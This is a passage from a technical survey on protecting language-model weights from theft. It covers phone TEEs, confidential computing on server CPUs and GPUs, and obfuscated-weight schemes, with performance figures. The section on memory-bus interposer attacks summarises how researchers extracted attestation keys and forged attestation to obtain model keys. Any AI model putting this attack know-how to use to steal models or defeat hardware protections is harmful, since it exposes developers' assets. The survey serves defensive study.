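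TZ-LLM's relative slowdown was greatest at medium prompt lengths, which the averages in that row don't show. With prompts of 128 tokens, it took 22.2 to 55.3% longer than the unprotected model to produce its first token. With 512 tokens, it took only 10.2 to 15.2% longer, because the NPU was busy long enough for the extra work to be done in the meantime. With 32 tokens, both systems spent most of their time waiting for storage.

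An unprotected model that stays in memory all the time is much harder to match. Compared with such a model, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the conversations, which have short prompts, and 8.1 to 21.2% on the other two collections. Keeping some parameters in the TEE between requests narrows the gap but takes up memory that other apps could use.

Other apps ran slightly slower while the model was processing a prompt, with scores on a standard benchmark falling by up to 6.7%. An image-recognition program using the NPU at the same time as the language model ran up to 3.8% slower than when the two shared the NPU without protection. These slowdowns are small for a phone user, but the tests used a development board rather than a phone and did not measure battery use or heat.

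### What TZ-LLM has to trust

If TZ-LLM works as designed, an owner who takes complete control of Linux still can't read the parameters or their encryption key. The phone stores that key encrypted under a second, hardware-protected key, and the TEE's operating system releases the first key only to the language-model application. This avoids the weakness in CryptoTensors, whose loader holds the master key in ordinary memory.

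The protection depends on the TrustZone hardware, the secure monitor, the NPU, the TEE's operating system, the small driver and the inference program. Wang and colleagues added only 112 lines to the TEE's 17,000-line operating system, and they do not trust the TEE's other applications. The inference program is harder to keep small because it contains llama.cpp and the cryptography library OpenSSL, which are both far larger than the driver. If an attacker took over the inference program, TrustZone and the TEE's operating system would still protect the other applications' secrets, but not the model, because the inference program holds the decrypted parameters.

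TZ-LLM's threat model excludes physical attacks on TrustZone's unencrypted memory, such as a cold-boot attack, in which someone cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. This is a serious omission for a system meant to protect a model from the phone's owner, who has physical access to the phone and no time limit. Arm warns developers that off-chip memory is easier to read or alter than on-chip memory, and advises care over which secrets to store there. But a language model is far too large for on-chip memory, so developers have to put it in off-chip memory.

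The design also does not defend against side channels, which are indirect clues about a computation, such as its timing. It creates two of these by exposing to Linux how much memory each tensor needs and how long each NPU job takes. According to Wang and colleagues, these may reveal the model's structure but not the parameters' values. This leak hardly matters if the model's architecture is already public. Wang and colleagues also knew of no public case in which anyone had stolen a language model's parameters from a device through a side channel.

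TZ-LLM requires changes to both the phone's kernel and the TEE's operating system, which an app developer can't make alone. For now, the approach is better suited to a phone maker protecting its own model than to an independent developer selling one through an app store.

### Protecting memory page by page

Much of TZ-LLM's design deals with the rule that protected memory must be one unbroken block. *FlexServe*, from the same institute in Shanghai, avoids this rule by adding a small monitor beneath the phone's operating system, at the level where a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) would run. The monitor keeps a second set of page tables, the maps that translate addresses into physical locations. When the TEE needs memory, the operating system picks any free pages and the monitor removes them from the operating system's map. With 8 GB of memory already in use on the test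 board, allocating another 8 GB took 0.57 seconds this way, compared with 6.44 seconds when the memory had to be one unbroken block.

Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this approach. While the protection was active, the extra maps slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. The maps also don't stop a device from reading memory directly, so the monitor has to control every device's access. FlexServe's monitor does this, and it switches off the extra maps after the model has been idle for a while. Any parameters still in memory have to be erased before the maps are switched off, or the operating system could read them.

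FlexServe also handles the NPU differently, reusing the ordinary Linux driver, which the monitor moves into a sealed compartment whenever the TEE needs the NPU. A switch takes 0.21 milliseconds, and nobody has to write a second driver. But the rest of the time, the driver is exposed to a kernel that may be compromised. *FlexServe* argues that leftover driver settings are harmless because each NPU job starts afresh. This argument works well for stale settings but is weaker for driver code that an attacker has deliberately altered. If the code has been altered, the parameters' safety depends on the monitor, which allows the NPU to access only protected pages.

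On average, FlexServe produced its first token 2.44 times as fast as a version with contiguous memory, the NPU and pipelined loading. The team built that version to resemble TZ-LLM but did not run TZ-LLM itself, so the figure doesn't show how FlexServe compares with TZ-LLM. Without caching, FlexServe was 1.85 times as fast on average, and this advantage nearly disappeared when the rest of the memory was empty. Generation was about 3% slower than without protection. These tests, too, used a development board.

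The two systems also assume different attackers. *FlexServe* assumes that the phone starts with an uncompromised kernel and that an attacker breaks into it later. This fits a phone infected with malware, but it fits less well when the owner unlocks the phone and installs their own kernel before the monitor starts. Physical attacks and side channels are again out of scope.

### Virtual machines instead of TrustZone

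A protected virtual machine runs the model in its own full operating system, which the phone's main operating system can't inspect. Moon and colleagues built one on a Rockchip processor and gave it direct control of the NPU, using the manufacturer's unmodified driver. They reduced the virtual machine's software to 17.4 MB. Protected models ran at close to normal speed, but they were small networks for tasks such as recognising objects, far smaller than 8 GB. The approach needs no changes to the secure monitor, so it is easier to adopt than designs that require them. *FlexServe* objects that the second operating system takes up memory and that virtualisation slows the phone even when the model is idle.

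Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension to its newer processors, creates protected virtual machines called realms. A realm can run ordinary software unchanged and can grow as long as the phone has free memory. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses realms to separate a language model from the agent program that calls it. The model's owner sends the parameters only after each realm has proved by attestation what software it is running. The trusted computing base includes a manager of about 27,000 lines of code but excludes the hypervisor, which has about 300,000.

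No CCA hardware was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues published in April 2026, so they used a prototype on a development board. Queries took at most 5.14% longer than in ordinary processes on the same board. The largest model had only 1 billion parameters, though, and the board used no accelerator, so a typical chatbot query took almost five minutes whether or not the model was protected. Arm plans a further extension that would let realms use GPUs and NPUs. Wang and colleagues expect CCA hardware to encrypt memory as well, which would protect against an owner who reads the memory chips directly.

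## Running the whole model inside protected servers and GPUs

Unlike TrustZone, server processors from Intel and AMD offer enough protected memory for a whole language model and encrypt what the memory chips hold. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can join the protected environment, which gives the model a fast accelerator. The industry calls this combination confidential computing. A developer can use it to run a model in somebody else's data centre or on a server that the customer has bought.

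### Enclaves and protected virtual machines

Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program by running it in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor closes to the operating system and all other programs. Developers originally had to rewrite a program to split it into protected and unprotected parts. Many now use Gramine, a small layer of software that lets an ordinary program run in an enclave with few changes. The program still has to leave the enclave for some jobs, such as reading a file, and every exit takes time.

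Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine and gives it processor time, but can't read its memory. An ordinary Linux system with PyTorch runs inside without changes, which makes TDX and SEV-SNP much easier to use for language models. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which includes that whole Linux system, so a bug there could expose the parameters. TDX users also have to arrange disk encryption themselves, while Gramine encrypts stored files automatically (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025).

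In SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, a circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who cuts the power and reads the chips gets only ciphertext, a protection that was unavailable to TZ-LLM. But the encryption in servers is weaker than the version Intel once built into PCs. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and in doing so gave up the old version's protection against altered or replayed data. An 8 GB model would not have fitted within the old limit.

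### From the disk to the GPU

Suppose the 8 GB model from the first section will run on a server with a TDX virtual machine and one NVIDIA GPU. The file on disk is encrypted, and the developer has the key. In the procedure described in *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024), the developer requests an attestation report from the virtual machine, checks that the hardware is genuine and that the expected software is running, and only then sends the key.

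A loader inside the virtual machine decrypts the tensors. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the virtual machine's private memory, so the plaintext exists only within the processor chip. Neither the hypervisor nor the server's main operating system has the memory encryption key.

The GPU can't read that private memory either. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the parameters again and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU then fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe bus and decrypts it. A probe on this bus was enough to recover a whole model from an unprotected machine, but here it would record only ciphertext.

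Inside the GPU, the parameters are unencrypted, but a hardware firewall stops the processor and other devices from reading them. Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the successors to the Hopper generation, encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues state that the Hopper H100 does not and the Blackwell B100 does, though they had no B100 to test. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describe Blackwell's memory as protected only by access control. These two later papers are probably right, since Yin and Wang rely on a detailed reconstruction of the GPU's architecture. Asad and Grunseid also mention encryption in GPU memory, but they took the security for granted and measured only speed.

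A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this traffic, but Blackwell GPUs do.

| Where the data is | Encrypted? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Yes, with the developer's key | None needed |
| Virtual machine's private memory | Yes, by the processor | The processor blocks other software |
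| Bounce buffer and PCIe bus | Yes, by the GPU's driver | None, so the host can copy the ciphertext |
| GPU memory | No | Hardware firewall |
| NVLink | Not on Hopper, but on Blackwell | On Hopper, one customer gets the whole group of GPUs |

### What it costs on processors and on one H100

Chrapek and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two Intel servers. One server had two 32-core processors and the other had two 60-core processors, all with built-in units for multiplying matrices. For comparison, the team ran the 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 GPU with 94 GB of memory, rented from Microsoft's cloud.

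| Protected system | Compared with | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | The same server without protection | 4.8 to 6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | The same server without protection | 5.5 to 10.7% |
| TDX, one processor | An ordinary virtual machine | 3.0 to 7.0% |
| H100 | An unprotected H100 | 4.4 to 7.5% |

Part of TDX's slowdown comes from using a virtual machine, which slows the model by 1.8 to 5.4% even without protection. Many cloud customers already accept that slowdown. Five other models of 6 to 8 billion parameters slowed by 3.1 to 13.1%, so the effect is not limited to Llama 2. On a single processor, every system generated each word in less than the 200 milliseconds people take to read one.

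Performance was much worse when a model used both processors in a server. TDX lost 12 to 24%, and SGX became up to 230% slower. The processors encrypt the link between them, but SGX was slow mainly because it treated all the memory as one pool, so data could end up far from the processor that needed it. The 70-billion-parameter model was too big for one processor's memory, and it missed the 200-millisecond target under TDX.

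The team also calculated the cost of a million tokens at Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered one request at a time, the protected H100 cost up to twice as much as protected CPUs. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length changed the CPUs' 86% cost advantage to a 10% disadvantage. A model this small leaves most of an H100 idle, so the comparison is of little use for large models. It is more useful to a customer buying a server for a small office, since the team priced the H100 at about $30,000 and a 32-core CPU at $2,130.

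### Blackwell, and several GPUs together

Measured slowdowns on Blackwell GPUs range from almost none to nearly 40%, mostly because of differences in software. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs under TDX. Yin and Wang, of Phala, which makes software for confidential servers, tested B300 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. Both teams found that a protected GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed, with matrix multiplication on the B300 running at 99.8% of its normal speed.

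The delay arises between the processor and the GPU. To generate a token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that each one took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. They give a simple formula for the delay:

*extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds*

When vLLM ran a 9-billion-parameter model, each step took about 2.28 milliseconds longer, which corresponds to roughly 185 commands. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. An inference program can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the commands once and having the GPU replay them all with a single order. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

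Copying results back from the GPU causes a second delay. Inference programs normally do this in the background while the GPU starts on the next token. With protection on, the program has to wait for each copy to finish. On the B300, this and other small transfers reduced the throughput of four language models by 13 to 28% in vLLM's default configuration. For one of the models, Yin and Wang recovered more than half of the loss just by turning off the setting meant to overlap the copies with other work.

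| GPUs | Model and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes | About 3% |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default vLLM | 21% |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM with one setting changed | 9% |

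SGLang is another widely used inference program. Most of the remaining 9% slowdown occurs because the program stops overlapping its copies, which also slows down an unprotected GPU. With the setting changed on both the protected and unprotected GPUs, the gap was only about 1%.

Yin and Wang also found that loading was slow. vLLM's usual loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model from OpenAI, into a protected B300. Their own loader took 8.4 seconds because it opens several secure channels in advance and uses them in parallel. They call the difference a 34-fold slowdown from the protection, but both times are for protected GPUs, so they only show the difference between the loaders. Neither time includes decrypting an encrypted model file. CryptoTensors added roughly 90 to 100 seconds when it loaded a model of about this size.

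With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink reduces its speed by 10 to 18%. The effect on the model's performance depends on how the GPUs divide the work. If they split every matrix between them, they must exchange results at every layer. Asad and Grunseid found that the performance loss with this arrangement rose from 9.0 to 14.5% when the prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A different model, which kept the attention step for each request on one GPU, lost 11.1% with the short prompt and 1.9% with the long one. The relative loss is also larger for short answers. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% when it wrote only 256 tokens, because processing the prompt involves the most traffic between GPUs.

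Hopper protected NVLink by giving one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. A B300 server can divide its eight GPUs among several customers. Yin and Wang ran two protected virtual machines side by side, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. But the software that sets up these divisions runs on the untrusted side, and attestation doesn't yet cover it, so a developer can verify the GPUs but not the routing between them. Yin and Wang don't report any attack that exploits this, and a machine with a single GPU doesn't have the problem.

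### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, two research teams showed that someone with physical access can defeat these protections cheaply. Both placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its socket.

The attacks exploit the fact that server memory encryption is deterministic. The processor computes the ciphertext from a fixed key *K*, the address *a* and the data *d*:

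*C = Encrypt(K, a, d)*

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory bus carries the same ciphertext twice. An observer who knows what value a ciphertext stands for can recognise that value when it appears again. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the PC version of SGX avoided this by changing an input to the encryption at every write.

An attacker can recognise values in this way only when there are few possibilities, as at certain moments when a program signs a message. The parameters are much harder to read because the cipher processes 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte parameters have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many for a dictionary. But an attacker who recovers a signing key does not need to read the parameters off the bus.

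| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD protection | Not attacked | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| What the attackers obtained | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

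The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer made from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the attestation key takes 45 minutes or less.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, actively interferes with the traffic by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. This lets the attacker read and write memory that the processor should protect. Of the three attacks, this one comes closest to copying parameters directly. The researchers name data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and say the attack leaves no trace.

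TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000. They also had to modify the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner can easily do. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. It extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

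With that key, the team could sign a report stating that any program on any processor was running inside SGX or TDX. NVIDIA's attestation did not prevent this, because they could present a genuine report from another computer's GPU as their own. They ran a language-model application that passed both checks despite having no protection. An attacker could use the same trick to get a model's decryption key from a key broker, which a later section explains.

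On AMD's newest processors, a feature called ciphertext hiding keeps the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It doesn't hide encrypted data crossing the memory bus, and the team recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The program used a version of OpenSSL written to avoid leaking secrets through its timing.

TEE.fail affects every generation of Intel processor used in the speed tests above. Chrapek and colleagues considered protected processors more secure than protected GPUs, partly because processors encrypt their memory. TEE.fail considerably weakens that argument. GPU memory is unencrypted, but on the H100, B200 and B300 it sits in the same package as the GPU chip, with no socket for an interposer. Jain and colleagues still warn that hardware probing could recover weights from that memory.

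*Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software and requires no physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then read out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. Milan is an older generation, but the attack shows that a flaw in the chip's firmware can expose the same kind of secret as an interposer can.

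### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings, but reply that they never promised protection against this kind of attacker. Intel (2025), citing its own 2021 paper, states that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay when an attacker has physical access. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD planned no fixes for physical attacks, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

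Buyers of these systems may have a different impression. Asad and Grunseid, for example, write that confidential computing protects a model from people with physical access, among others.

Intel and AMD offer some partial remedies. Intel recommends a stricter memory mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect addresses, but it doesn't claim that the mode helps against attacks that only observe memory traffic. AMD has fixed at least one flaw that it considered out of scope. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released updates in December 2025 for a firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit. Deterministic encryption is harder to remove because it is built into the circuit. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change it in existing processors. In September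 2026, Sakurai still saw no realistic prospect of a hardware fix that year.

Since then, work has focused mainly on proving who controls a server. Ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it owns. A developer checks that the number in the attestation report matches the certificate, which takes about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who has stolen a key from one processor can't use it to impersonate a processor in the data centre, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

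Intel is working on a similar scheme for SGX and TDX. In July, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) published a draft format for such ownership statements, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Intel's first tool for the scheme so far only collects the processors' identifiers, according to a forum post by the moderator Benny_Intel. AMD has a special attestation key that shows which cloud provider runs a machine, but intends it only for cloud providers.

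### When the customer owns the building

File encryption stops a thief who has only the model file. Confidential computing also protects against a server owner who controls the operating system, which CryptoTensors can't do. A memory dump from the host contains ciphertext, and the firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's memory. An attacker who controls the host's software still can't copy the parameters without finding a flaw like the one in Milan. Another tenant of the server has fewer privileges than the host, so the same barriers apply.

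Protection against an attacker with physical access depends on who guards the machine. In a large cloud provider's data centre, a dishonest technician would have to install an interposer without colleagues noticing. A developer who trusts the provider to prevent this can reasonably put a valuable model there and use an ownership certificate to check that the model has not ended up elsewhere.

A customer who keeps the server in its own building has the physical access, kernel control and time that TEE.fail requires. The equipment costs a small fraction of the price of one H100. An ownership certificate doesn't help, because it would only confirm that the machine belongs to the customer, the party the developer wants to keep from copying the model. The attack needs to succeed only once, since the customer can keep the decrypted parameters even if Intel or the developer later rejects the stolen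 key.

The developer could ask a hosting company to keep the server and sign for it, but this would not work for the many customers who want the model on their own premises because their data must not leave. For them, confidential computing makes theft harder but not impossible. A thief would have to act deliberately, which would be hard to explain in court.

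## Obfuscated weights on an untrusted accelerator

Many machines have a TEE but no accelerator that can join it. Confidential computing on NVIDIA hardware needs a recent high-end GPU such as the H100, which costs more than 15 times as much as NVIDIA's consumer RTX 4090, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). TZ-LLM brought an NPU into a phone's TEE, but this required changes to the phone's kernel. Partitioned execution works with an ordinary GPU or NPU, which remains untrusted and computes with disguised parameters, called obfuscated weights. The TEE keeps the secrets needed to undo the disguise in the results.

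Running the whole model in a small TEE is very slow. *TransLinkGuard*, by Li and colleagues, cites a slowdown of about 50 times, and *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, reports 112 times. Most of the slowdown probably comes from losing the GPU and moving gigabytes of parameters through secure memory, which Xiong and colleagues say is typically capped at 128 MB on customers' devices. Server processors have far more protected memory, and Chrapek and colleagues found that SGX on these processors slowed a model by only about 5%.

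Splitting the work makes sense because a language model's arithmetic is unevenly distributed. When one token passes through a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the machine does about 16.8 million multiplications. Applying an activation function (a simple non-linear step between matrices) to the result takes only 4,096 operations. The large matrices also hold nearly all the parameters, so they have the greatest need for both acceleration and hiding.

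Some early designs put a few layers in the TEE and left the others in plaintext. For example, DarkneTZ protects the last layers and Serdab protects the first ones. This limits the TEE's computation, but an attacker can copy the plaintext layers and retrain the missing ones. Later designs therefore disguise the layers they send to the accelerator.

### The general scheme

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe these designs with a common notation. *W* is a secret weight matrix, *X* is the input to it, and *O* is the secret transformation:

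1. The TEE, or the developer beforehand, releases *O(W)* to the untrusted side.
2. The accelerator computes *X · O(W)*.
3. The TEE turns this result into *XW*.

The third step has to be much cheaper than multiplying *X* by *W*, or the TEE might as well do the whole job.

The most obvious disguise, in which the TEE adds a matrix *R* of random numbers with the same size as *W* and no pattern, fails this test. If the random numbers vary widely enough, *W + R* reveals almost nothing about *W*. The accelerator returns *X(W + R) = XW + XR*, and the TEE has to subtract *XR*. But computing *XR* takes 16.8 million multiplications, as many as computing *XW*, and the TEE can't do this in advance because *X* depends on the user's prompt. Storing the random matrices is also a problem, because they would occupy several gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to Xiong and colleagues.

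If the untrusted side sees both *X* and the recovered result *XW* for enough different inputs, it can solve linear equations for *W*, however the weights are disguised. Many designs therefore have the TEE add a one-time pad, a fresh set of random numbers, to the data it sends to the accelerator.

### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues found that seven published designs are all built from four simple transformations. In the table, *X* has *m* rows, one for each token, and *W* is an *n* × *n* matrix. *Y* is the result the accelerator returns. The last column gives the TEE's work for one token when *n* = 4,096.

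| Building block | Released weights | Recovery in the TEE | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | *W + S* | *Y − XS* | *m* × the number of non-zero entries in *S* | 168,000 multiplications if 1% of entries are non-zero |
| Low-rank mask | *W + ABᵀ* | *Y − (XA)Bᵀ* | About 2*mnr* | 16,000 multiplications if *r* = 2 |
| Column permutation | *WΠ* | *YΠ⁻¹* | Copying in memory | No arithmetic |
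| Column scaling | *WD* | *YD⁻¹* | *mn* | 4,096 divisions |

A sparse mask *S* is almost all zeros, so it changes only a few entries of *W*. A low-rank mask changes nearly all of them, but the TEE builds it from two matrices, *A* and *B*, with only *r* columns each. The permutation *Π* puts the columns of *W* in a secret order, and the diagonal matrix *D* multiplies each column by its own secret number.

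A small example combines scaling and permutation. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input is (1, 1), so the correct result is (4, 6). The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, which gives the rows (2, 10) and (6, 20). It then swaps the columns and sends the accelerator the resulting matrix, with rows (10, 2) and (20, 6). The accelerator multiplies the input by this matrix and returns (30, 8). The TEE swaps the two numbers to get (8, 30), then divides them by 2 and 5 respectively to recover (4, 6).

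If the low-rank mask *ABᵀ* is built from the columns *A* = (1, 2) and *B* = (3, 1), its rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2). The released matrix then has the rows (4, 3) and (9, 6), and the accelerator returns (13, 9). The TEE multiplies the input by *A* to get 3, then multiplies 3 by *Bᵀ* to get (9, 3). Subtracting this from (13, 9) gives (4, 6) again. This saves no work with matrices this small, but at *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 2 the TEE does about a thousandth of the accelerator's work.

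A designer can use several of these disguises on the same matrix, and the TEE's costs simply add up. Zhou and colleagues proved that every efficient combination, in any order and of any length, can be written as

*O(W) = (W + S + L) D Π*,

where *L* is a low-rank mask. Two permutations in a row amount to one permutation, for instance, and scaling a sparse mask leaves it sparse. Piling on more layers of the same four disguises therefore never produces a new kind of protection.

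### How TransLinkGuard locks a model

TransLinkGuard uses only permutations on the weights, and adds a one-time pad to protect the permutations. It shuffles the rows of most matrices rather than the columns, so the secret is the order in which the input's entries must be arranged. If the matrix above has its rows swapped, to (3, 4) and (1, 2), the input (5, 7) gives (22, 34), which is wrong. The swapped input (7, 5) gives (26, 38), the same result as the original matrix gives for (5, 7). The TEE puts the input in the right order, a step Li and colleagues call authorisation.

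A transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, is a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, followed by a block with two large matrices, *W_a* and *W_b*. Before shipping the model, the developer picks a secret permutation *π_i* for each layer *i*. The developer shuffles the rows of the matrices that read the layer's input and the columns of the one that produces the attention block's output. For the query matrix *W_q*, one of those that read the input, the locked version is *π_iᵀW_q*. When the input *x* arrives in the order *xπ_i*, the two permutations cancel:

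*(xπ_i)(π_iᵀW_q) = xW_q*.

The accelerator can then run the whole attention block without help, and the output *y* comes out in the same shuffled order, *yπ_i*. It also fits *W_a*, whose rows have the same order. The accelerator multiplies by *W_a*, applies the activation function and gets an unshuffled intermediate result, *a*. The next layer has a different permutation, *π_{i+1}*, so the TEE now has to step in:

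1. The TEE adds a fresh one-time pad *m* to *a*, shuffles the sum and sends back *(a + m)π_{i+1}*.
2. The accelerator multiplies this by *W_b*, whose rows the developer has shuffled to match. The result is *aW_b + mW_b*.
3. The TEE subtracts *mW_b*, adds *y* and normalises the sum, which finishes the layer. It returns the output *z* in the order that the next layer needs, *zπ_{i+1}*.

The pad and the permutation hide each other. Without the pad, the untrusted side could compare *a* with *aπ_{i+1}* and read off the new position of each number. If the numbers were padded but not shuffled, it could subtract *a* from *a + m* and learn the pad. The pad also hides the unshuffled *z* from the untrusted side, which could otherwise match it with *zπ_{i+1}*.

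Calculating *mW_b* takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE was supposed to avoid. Li and colleagues therefore have the developer calculate it beforehand, or have the TEE do so when idle. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies this shortcut as a weak point, which the next section discusses.

The TEE takes part in every request, so a copy of the locked model on another machine produces nonsense. With CryptoTensors, by contrast, anyone who gets the master key once can use the model indefinitely. The customer's ordinary memory never holds the model in its original order, and the permutations and pads are all the developer has to deliver to the TEE in secret. A thief guessing one permutation of 4,096 positions would face a number of possibilities about 13,000 digits long. The first layer is less well protected because TransLinkGuard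 leaves its input, and therefore its attention matrices, in the normal order.

Li and colleagues tested the design on five models, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The attackers copied the locked weights and trained them on about 1% of the original training data. Their surrogate models were on average 1.01 times as accurate as those of attackers who knew only the architecture, compared with 2.5 times when the model was unprotected. On school mathematics problems, the surrogate of Llama 2 reached 0.5% accuracy with TransLinkGuard and 43% without it. The protected model's accuracy was within 0.02 percentage points of the original's.

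These tests measure how well training repairs a shuffled model. They don't include an attacker who compares the shuffled weights with a public model to work out the original order, which is how later attacks succeeded. The TEE did less than 0.1% of the arithmetic, but Li and colleagues did not measure running time or count the overhead of moving data in and out of the TEE.

### CoreGuard and the cost of moving data

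*CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, does calculate how much data different designs move between the TEE and the accelerator when Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters produces one token from a 128-token input. Its table includes ShadowNet, an older design for image networks that disguises each linear layer separately.

| Design | Share of arithmetic in the TEE | Transfers | Data moved |
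|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | 26% | 448 | 1,310 MB |
| Soter | 20% | 90 | 282 MB |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.008% | 155 | 636 MB |
| CoreGuard | 0.0002% | 5 | 20.5 MB |

TransLinkGuard's 155 transfers consist of five for each of the 31 junctions between the model's 32 layers. At about 1 GB per second, the transfer rate Li and colleagues give for TrustZone, ShadowNet would need 1.3 seconds per token just to move data. This overstates the delay for long answers, because it assumes that all 128 tokens cross the boundary again for each new one. Inference programs normally store the results for earlier tokens, so later transfers could be about a hundredth of the size. The number of transfers would stay the same, however, and each one interrupts the accelerator.

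CoreGuard avoids most transfers by using the same permutation *π* for all the locked layers. It shuffles the rows of the matrices applied to a layer's input, as before, and also the columns of the matrices that produce its output. Each locked layer then outputs *zπ*, which is already in the order the next layer needs, so the TEE authorises the input only once, using the same pad and steps as in TransLinkGuard.

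The authorisation happens halfway through the model, and the layers before that point keep their original order. Locking every layer would protect the model less, because layers that share a permutation work with one another, and an attacker would only have to retrain the first layer to feed the rest correctly. Starting the permutation in the middle leaves two halves that each work but don't fit together, and Li and colleagues argue that an attacker then has to retrain at least half of the parameters.

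The attacker in these tests had the full training set for a task. Surrogates built from a CoreGuard model's weights were on average 1.17 times as accurate as surrogates built without the weights. The ratio was 1.07 for TransLinkGuard and 9.58 for no protection. CoreGuard gives up some security for speed. It leaves half of the layers unshuffled, and someone who finds the permutation at any one locked layer can unlock all the others.

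### Scaling the weights, then masking them

Soter, from 2022, is older than TransLinkGuard and uses a simpler disguise. An earlier system, Slalom, masked the data sent to the accelerator but left the weights in plaintext. Soter multiplies all the weights in an offloaded layer by one secret number *μ*. Because *X(μW) = μ(XW)*, the TEE recovers the result by dividing by *μ*. This is column scaling with the same factor for every column, and it is a weak disguise because it leaves all the ratios between weights unchanged. Soter also runs a random selection of layers inside the TEE, about 20% in the tests above, which is why the TEE does such a large share of the arithmetic.

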